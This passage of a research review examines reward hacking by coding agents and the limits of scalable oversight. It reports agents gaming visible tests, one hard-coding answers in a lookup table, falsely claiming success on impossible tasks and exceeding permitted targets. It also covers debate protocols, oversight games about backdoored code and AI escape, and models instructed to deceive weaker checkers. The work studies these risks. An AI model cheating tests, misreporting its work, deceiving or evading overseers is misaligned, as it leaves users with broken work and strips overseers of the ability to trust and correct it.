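Instructions forbidding hacks made them less common in all five models but did not eliminate them. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of the models hacked slightly less when told this.

How often models took a shortcut also depended on the type of shortcut. In a wider comparison of twelve models, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used a planted bug in 28% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the solution in 1.8% of runs and used a bug in 36%. A demonstration that offered only hidden solutions would have made both models look almost perfectly honest.

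### Long programs and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks. They had coding agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that checked each feature separately, and withheld tests that checked the same features in combination. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might check all three in a single query. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification, and the reference program passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests an agent's program passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed.

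Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the length of the program. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. For programs over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that are hard to combine, and some long ones divide easily into parts.

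Less thorough testing of long programs may also explain some of the growth in the gap. Short programs had 53 visible tests on average and long ones had 54, although the long ones had about nine times as many lines. This makes the experiment more like the maker's situation, where work on the servers is also reviewed less thoroughly than work on the tickets. But it means the gap could grow with length even if the agents behaved the same way.

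A more serious objection is that the gap measures inability, since an agent may build each feature honestly and then fail to make the features work together. Several results support this reading. Models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps, though one might expect more capable models to be better at gaming tests. When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that worked alone but not in combination. They also showed the agents tests of combined features, which should have closed the gap if the agents had merely been neglecting what nobody checked. This cut the gap on the database from 35 points to 9, but barely changed it on several other programs and widened it by 25 points on a C compiler.

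In at least one flagrant exploit, an agent working on the C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up the answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that ran the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

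The objection is therefore mostly right about the agents' conduct. *SpecBench* gives strong evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of long programs, but only weak evidence that agents cheat more when programs are long. Honest failures and cheating both count as reward hacking under the definition above, which doesn't require intent. A backup system that passes its tests but loses data does the same harm in either case. The difference matters when the maker looks for a remedy, because a more capable agent may avoid honest failures without being less willing to cheat.

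### When the honest route is closed

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) separated cheating from failure more directly in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test cases in a file the agents could read and edit. They used hidden tests, automatic checks for edited files and language model judges to flag suspicious solutions, which a person then reviewed.

Three commercial agents running models from 2025 rarely cheated on 145 clearly stated problems. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers into its code once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI altered a testing file once. The agents cheated at a much higher rate on the other nine problems, which were faulty. For example, the tests might accept only one of several correct answers, with no way to tell which. On these nine, Codex cheated four times, Claude Code three times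 and Gemini CLI twice, though nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

Gabor and colleagues also compared models of different ages and found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less. They warn that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60% of the problems in a test and cheats on a quarter of the rest, so that it cheats on 10% of all problems. Its successor honestly solves 92% and also cheats on a quarter of the rest, so it cheats on only 2% of all problems, even though it is just as likely to cheat on a problem it cannot solve. On a harder test, where the successor honestly solved only 60%, its overall cheating rate would be 10% again.

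Developers can measure how an agent behaves when it is stuck by giving it tasks that nobody could complete honestly, where the right response is to report that the task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues, who think that misbehavior by stuck agents gets worse on harder tasks, cite two such results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. The two rates are not comparable, since the first counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false claims of success.

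A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's results for five models. Without special instructions, the models cheated on between 37.5% and 45% of the tasks. When Anthropic told them not to, the rates ranged from 12.5% for Opus 4.7 to 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts for each. If so, the margin of error on 45% is about 15 points either way, and the rates without special instructions are too close to rank the models.

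The effect of the instruction did not carry over reliably to other kinds of work. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, also gives cheating rates for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

These rates matter more in deployment the more often an agent meets an impossible task. If 2% of server jobs had no honest solution, perhaps because the agent lacked a permission it needed, an agent that cheated on 45% of those jobs would cheat on 0.9% of all jobs. If all 200 tickets had honest solutions, the trial could not have revealed this cheating.

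Newer models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before, according to the news site Forkast. The next generation did much better on at least one test, in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

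A fall from 48% to zero is a large improvement on that test, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be above zero, and the test doesn't show how the model behaves on other kinds of impossible task. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Risk over many steps

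Longer tasks would be riskier even if no single step were harder. If every step carries the same independent risk, the earlier formula for clean tickets in a row also gives the chance that every step in a run is clean. With a risk of 0.1% per step, 98% of 20-step runs are clean, but only 14% of 2,000-step runs are.

Suppose each of the 200 tickets took 20 steps, and a stretch of server work takes 2,000. The whole trial then had 4,000 steps, the equivalent of two stretches of server work. Because all 200 tickets were clean, we can be 95% confident that the risk per step is at most about 0.075%. If the risk were that high, only 22% of stretches of server work would be clean. To show that at least 95% would be, the maker would need about 5,840 clean tickets, or 59 clean stretches of server work.

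Much lower risks also add up over long runs. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions (single responses). If each completion were one step and every step carried a 0.01% risk, about 18% of 2,000-step runs would include at least one such attempt. This is a rough guide, because the reported rate is an upper limit, covers only the attempts that the monitoring caught, and averages over easy and hard work.

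A constant risk per step is often a bad assumption. The table shows how much the results for long runs depend on it.

| Pattern of risk | Clean 20-step runs | Clean 2,000-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% at every step | 98% | 14% |
| No risk in half of runs, 0.2% per step in the other half | 98% | 51% |
| No risk for the first 100 steps, then 0.1% per step | 100% | 15% |
| Bursts of ten unsafe acts, with a 0.01% chance of one starting at each step | 99.8% | 82% |

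The first two patterns look the same in short runs, but the share of long runs that are clean is more than three times as high in one as in the other. Risk can vary between runs if only some contain an impossible job, or if the agent has a weakness that only certain servers expose. Assuming a constant risk then makes long runs look worse than they are.

Delayed risk is more dangerous for the maker, because no number of 20-step tickets would reveal it. Roth and colleagues found a similar delay when they let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The models often played several games before their first hack, so a trial of single games would have missed much of the cheating.

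After its first hack, a model almost always hacked again in later games. When unsafe acts come in bursts, more long runs are free of them than when the same number are spread evenly, but they do more damage in the runs that go wrong. The first and last patterns in the table both average one unsafe act per 1,000 steps. An overseer who stops each burst after its first act would prevent nine-tenths of the unsafe acts in the last pattern but none in the first.

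## Overseers less able than the agent they check

The engineer who reviewed the 200 tickets could probably judge a small fix at least as well as the agent could write it, but that may not be true of the server work. The capability gap is how much more able a producer is than its overseer, and scalable oversight is the search for oversight methods that still work when that gap is large. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, and no known research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

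Toy tasks have known answers, so someone can check the work without the new oversight scheme. Experimenters therefore have to create the gap between overseer and agent artificially. They withhold the answers from the overseer, and either hide evidence that the agent sees, as in the 2018 digit game, or choose an overseer with less skill or knowledge.

### A model between lay people and experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it and ran a first experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks, and clinicians then grade the result. The lay people are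 in roughly the position of anyone overseeing a system more able than themselves, since they have a capable but unreliable assistant and no sure way to check it. Researchers revise the oversight scheme and repeat the exercise, hoping to find one that works at the first attempt, before any expert grades the results.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software, with a user who can neither fully describe the program they want nor reliably check what the model builds. It measures success by how close the result comes to what an expert supervisor would get. The maker of the coding agent could similarly have a junior engineer review the agent's work and a senior engineer audit the same changes afterwards.

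The 2022 experiment simplified the full design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, which ranges from high-school to professional level. Five others answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a separate set without it.

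| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both tasks. They also beat their own unaided scores by 18 points on one task and 28 on the other.

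These figures leave out one participant from each group. The two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they lacked the gap in ability that the experiment was meant to study. Excluding them follows from the design, but Bowman and colleagues concede that it makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. This probably mattered little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

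More worryingly, the model's help made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use, and presented the experiment mainly as evidence that researchers can study the problem with existing models.

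### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A person and a model together can score higher than either does alone, even if the person never catches one of the model's errors. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest, and so scores 55%. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 76%. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for the exam questions. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97%, 2 points more than the model alone. The strategy has no advantage once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

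*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the 2022 data and suggests that something like this happened on the exam questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had been exposing the model's errors by questioning it, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

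That inference is weaker than it looks, because people may have talked longer about harder questions and so done worse after long conversations even if the questioning helped. The pattern also didn't appear in the story questions, where participants often asked the model for quotations and checked them against the text. Deference is a plausible explanation for the exam results but not the story results.

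Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects that few participants would know. Every question had two possible answers. They chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right exactly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
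| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Basic help | A chat with GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's written answer, then about 20 minutes of web research |
| Extra help for half the participants | The model's arguments for both answers | GPT-4's suggestions on what to research |
| Accuracy with basic help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy with extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 75% | 75% |

In the first study, participants scored about 56% before the chat and about 70% after it, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. In the second, participants did research and scored about the same as the model. Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen one.

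The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Participants who found support for any one of the model's claims may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

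These studies tested simple schemes on older models, and experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to help. They don't show that better schemes would fail, but they do show that an oversight experiment needs to compare its results with those from simply accepting the producer's output. Bowman and colleagues' participants did better than that baseline, and Recchia and colleagues' did not.

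Overall accuracy can also hide whether people get better at catching the model's mistakes, which matters most for safety. In the first study, people who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not clearly higher. If 98% of a coding agent's changes are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The agent's maker should therefore measure what share of the unsafe changes the reviewer catches.

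### How the odds change as the gap widens

A sandwiching experiment gives a result for one overseer and one model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how such results change as models improve. They describe oversight as a game between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, for each role. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then:

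P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is one in eleven.

These scores measure skill at one game. As a stand-in for general ability, Engels and colleagues took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game depends on general ability *g* as follows:

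- If *g* is below a threshold *g*₁, skill stays at a low plateau, because the model cannot really play.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line.
- Above *g*₂, skill stays at a high plateau, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

Engels and colleagues first checked the curve on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' scores showed both plateaus, though some of the weaker models were well off the curve. The researchers then tested four games that look more like oversight.

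| Game | What the Guard must do | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
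| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that maximized this product.

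Extra steps help only if a Guard has an advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose that advantage is 400 points, and skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. The first Guard must oversee a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher than its own. In a single step, their game scores are equal and oversight succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. Without the Guard's advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

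The estimates in the table are rough because they extrapolate to a 400-point gap, and the strongest model in the data was only 274 points above the weakest. At that gap, the judge in debate does hardly better than chance. The figure for debate is much higher than the others because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, while random players almost never win the other three games.

The backdoor estimate may be too pessimistic. More able models won more often because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Once a model nearly always writes a working backdoor, it has little room left to improve in this way, so the Houdini's line should flatten unless the backdoors also become harder to detect. In the wargames, a language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends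 partly on what that model treated as plausible.

### Overseers near their ceiling

Engels and colleagues assumed in these estimates that neither the overseer nor the agent had reached the plateau where more ability no longer improves performance. In a toy demonstration, the overseer has often reached it. If an engineer already catches every dangerous line in a ten-line fix, for example, a more able engineer could not do better.

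Suppose a Guard's game score has leveled off at 1,300, so that making the Guard more capable no longer raises it. The Guard wins 85% of the time against a Houdini with a score of 1,000, but only 36% of the time against one with a score of 1,400. Nobody could predict this drop from the first win rate alone, because it depends on the current scores and not on which of them can still rise.

The producer can be at its ceiling too. In the counting game, all programs that have found the best strategy play equally well, so a more capable model can't use its extra ability. An experimenter could therefore bring in more capable models and see no decline in the Guard's results, but this would not show that the scheme holds up as producers improve.

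A harder task has its own curve, probably with higher thresholds. An engineer at the top of the curve for tickets might be on the slope for server work, where better tools or more training would help, or below the lower threshold, where modest improvements would make no difference.

The maker can check whether its trial is on a plateau by varying the overseer's ability. It could plant faults in some of the tickets and have both junior and senior engineers review them. If the two groups catch the same share of the faults, the trial cannot show how the review depends on the reviewer's ability, and the maker needs faults that the junior engineers sometimes miss. It should vary the agent's ability too.

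### Debate with a weaker judge

Two experiments from 2024 seem to disagree about whether debate helps a weaker judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers and supported them with quotations, which a program checked against the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and 88% with the debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

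The study also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. With a consultant, human judges answered 78% of questions correctly and model judges 54%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge could not see a source text, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers. But when the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters differed only in being more able, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

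Where the experiments overlap, their results consistently show that debate helps when the judge lacks information that the debaters can supply and the judge can trust, such as a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested only a gap in information and that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The digit game has the same limitation, since its debaters could not misreport a pixel. An engineer reviewing an agent's code can usually see all of it, and the difficulty is understanding it. This is closer to the tasks on which debate helped little.

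Consultancy is also easy to beat. In both experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use of AI resembles consultancy, because a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But there the model picks the answer. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates where one side chose its answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

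### Checking in advance whether a critic will help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for a way to predict when debate will help a judge that can see everything. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the proposer's output.

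The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. For a sample of correct verdicts, the table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
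|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and a single independent review did as well as a full debate.

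Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. They recommend testing both conditions before relying on debate. In their data, both conditions held in the three pairings that gained from debate and failed in the two that did not.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. A measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three pairings that gained above the other two one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also examined the judge's ability and how much better the critic was at checking solutions than at producing them, and neither predicted the gains. If all three measures were unrelated to debate and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would produce that ranking is about 27%. Because the two conditions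 always held or failed together, the data cannot show whether both are necessary. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, as Elasky and colleagues point out, so general ability might explain the pattern.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in an online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* This brought the total to eight combinations of models and subject, and debate produced gains in five of them. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, gained on mathematics. Its judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 after hearing only the proposer's argument, but 0.750 after seeing only the solution. Debate avoided the harm of a one-sided argument but did not improve on giving this judge no argument. A reader objected that macro-F1 might favor debate by rewarding judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied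 that plain accuracy had also risen in all five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

Checking in advance whether the critic beats the judge is difficult in practice because it requires problems with known answers. The maker could plant faults in server work, though these may be easier to find than real ones, or pay experts to settle a sample of real cases, which would require experts who are able to judge the work. Showing that the critic beats the judge on tickets would not establish that it also does so on the servers.

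The post also casts doubt on the second condition. It reports that judges mostly seemed to go along with the critic, even though they were told to solve the problem themselves. In the stronger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, because critics tend to err on hard ones. But a judge that largely copies its critic is only as reliable as the critic, and nobody had given the critics in these experiments a reason to deceive.

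## Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Benign and adversarial producers can both do bad work, but only an adversarial one tries to get it past the overseer. The maker of the coding agent has so far assumed that its agent is benign. If that is wrong, the engineer's record of catching the agent's accidental mistakes is a poor guide to how well the review will work.

The overseer's error rate with a benign producer is an average over whatever mistakes happen to occur. An adversarial producer can always submit the kind of bad work the overseer is worst at noticing, so the error rate then depends on how often the overseer misses that kind.

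Suppose the maker collects 1,000 faulty changes that its agent made by accident and asks the engineer to review them. Most are ordinary bugs. A few are combination faults, which look harmless and cause damage only when combined with a change made days earlier.

| Kind of fault | Number | Caught by the engineer | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 960 | 949 | 98.9% |
| Combination | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
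| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The engineer misses 5% of the accidental faults, but would miss 97.5% of the bad changes from an agent that submitted only combination faults. If a share *wₖ* of accidental faults are of kind *k*, and the overseer catches a share *cₖ* of that kind, then:

catch rate with a benign producer = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

catch rate in the worst case = the smallest of *c*₁, *c*₂, …

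The second line does not depend on how common each kind of accidental fault is. If the engineer learned to catch every ordinary fault, the average would rise to 96.1%, but the worst case would stay at 2.5%. The maker might not know that combination faults exist. If one accidental fault in 1,000 were a combination fault, a sample of 200 would contain none 82% of the time.

In the worst case, a deceptive agent exploits the overseer's weaknesses. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because the agent may not know where the overseer is weak. But the developer cannot rule it out by collecting more examples of honest mistakes.

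### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists call a checking procedure complete if it accepts true claims from an honest producer, and sound if it rejects false claims whatever the producer does. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines both properties for a model that must submit a proof with its answer. The checker is complete if it accepts the model's own output whenever the answer is correct, and sound if it rejects every possible output with a wrong answer, including outputs that this model would never write.

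Practical procedures allow a small error in each:

- The soundness error δ is the highest chance, over all producer strategies, that the procedure accepts a false claim.
- The completeness error γ is the chance that it rejects a true claim from an honest producer.

Soundness and completeness figures mean little on their own, because a reviewer can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by approving everything. In the example, the soundness error is 97.5%, not the engineer's 5% miss rate, which describes only one producer's accidental mistakes.

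### Checks that hold against any strategy

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a procedure with a proven bound on its soundness error. Its main example is a conference organizer who must decide whether an AI-written schedule is free of conflicts:

1. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. Call the number of requirements *J*.
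2. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
3. A failed check ends the review, and the organizer rejects the schedule. A passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest chance that a schedule with a conflict passes a check.
4. The organizer accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the time for checks runs out first.

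A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of the *J* requirements, so each random check picks a broken requirement with probability at least 1/*J*. If the organizer carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, the schedule passes each check with probability at most *q* = 1 − *c*/*J*. A pass multiplies the score by 1/*q* and a failure sets it to zero, so the average score is at most 1. The score therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, which gives a soundness error of 5%. This bound doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it holds even for a model of unlimited ability.

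If there are 100 requirements and the organizer gets nine checks in ten right, reaching a 5% soundness error takes 332 passed random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only when a false claim has to break many requirements. If it had to break a quarter of them, 12 random checks would be enough.

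Mistakes also make true claims less certain to be accepted. The guarantee that the organizer will accept a good schedule is the product of the chances that each round goes right, so with a nine-in-ten chance in each of 332 rounds, it is practically zero. If the organizer errs once in 1,000 checks and the model always answers properly, the guarantee is still only 74%. The real chance of acceptance may be higher, because a mistake does not necessarily lead to a rejection.

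The method does better at checking the product of two large tables of numbers, where a classic random test exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, five of these tests limit the soundness error to 3.3%. If a person redoes the whole multiplication instead, the limit is 6.2%, because people are more likely to slip in a long calculation.

Server work resembles the schedule more than the multiplication. One unsafe step in a run of 2,000 is enough to make the run unsafe, and a check of one random step would find it one time in 2,000. Reducing the soundness error, which is the chance of missing that step, to 5% would take about 5,990 random checks, about three times the work of reading every step.

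The bound also requires a figure for the reviewer's reliability that holds for any answer the model writes, including one it has made hard to check. A success rate averaged over reviewers and tasks is not enough, and nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably.

### Telling a model to deceive

The same paper reports two stress tests in which language models played both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the correct answer to each of 198 hard science questions but was instructed to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. In a "strategic" version, the instructions added that the checker was a smaller model and that the defense should stay convincing.

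Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%) with the naive deceiver and 18 runs (9.1%) with the strategic one. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.31). According to the paper, these rates cover only two strategies and do not estimate the worst case. Haiku chose its own questions and did not follow the random-check procedure, so the proven bound does not apply to these runs.

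A comparison with honest runs supports the warning. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, its first answer was wrong on 47 of the same 198 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged. So Haiku let through a larger share of honest mistakes than of lies. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the checker is also weak, while the deceivers had to lie on every question, including the easy ones.

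The 6.1% and 9.1% are best read as a lower limit on how often a deceptive model of this ability could succeed, because a deceiver that could choose when to lie would probably succeed more often. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct.

### Flaws that neither side can find

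Debate is meant to handle deception by having a second model point out the lie. The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw in a false argument, but real debaters have limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about physics problems. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, such as one that let debaters avoid giving precise answers, but found another that they could not fix.

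The obfuscated-arguments problem is that a dishonest debater can often present a long argument in which some step is wrong but neither side knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being the bad one.

Their simplest example is a number too large for anyone to factor, though a quick test shows that it has factors. A dishonest debater argues that it has no factors because it has none below some value X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

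The judge cannot distrust every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. The opponent can then claim that it contains an error without being able to say where. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, they will all be correct in the honest one and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. Barnes and Christiano thought the factoring example would cause little trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But they found they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and these were harder to tell from honest ones.

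The problem undermines the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It could not have appeared in the digit game, because the whole argument there was at most six pixels.

### What the formal debate protocols assume

Two recent protocols avoid the problem by not requiring anyone to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and a prover that cannot locate the flaw cannot reliably show that any one of those probabilities is wrong.

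The same reply would defeat some correct arguments. The protocol therefore assumes that the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. This assumption is needed for completeness but not for soundness. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it.

Soundness is also weaker here than in the schedule example. It holds on average over a set of questions, so some individual lies could succeed, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

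*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that it holds for every question, and so that honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does. In its main example, an AI research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to believe this if most of the published papers support the assumption. The agent lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If most papers do not in fact support it, the agent must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed. An opponent who checks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie.

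If the agent says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper could change the outcome, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, an agent that relies on such a sensitive argument loses at once.

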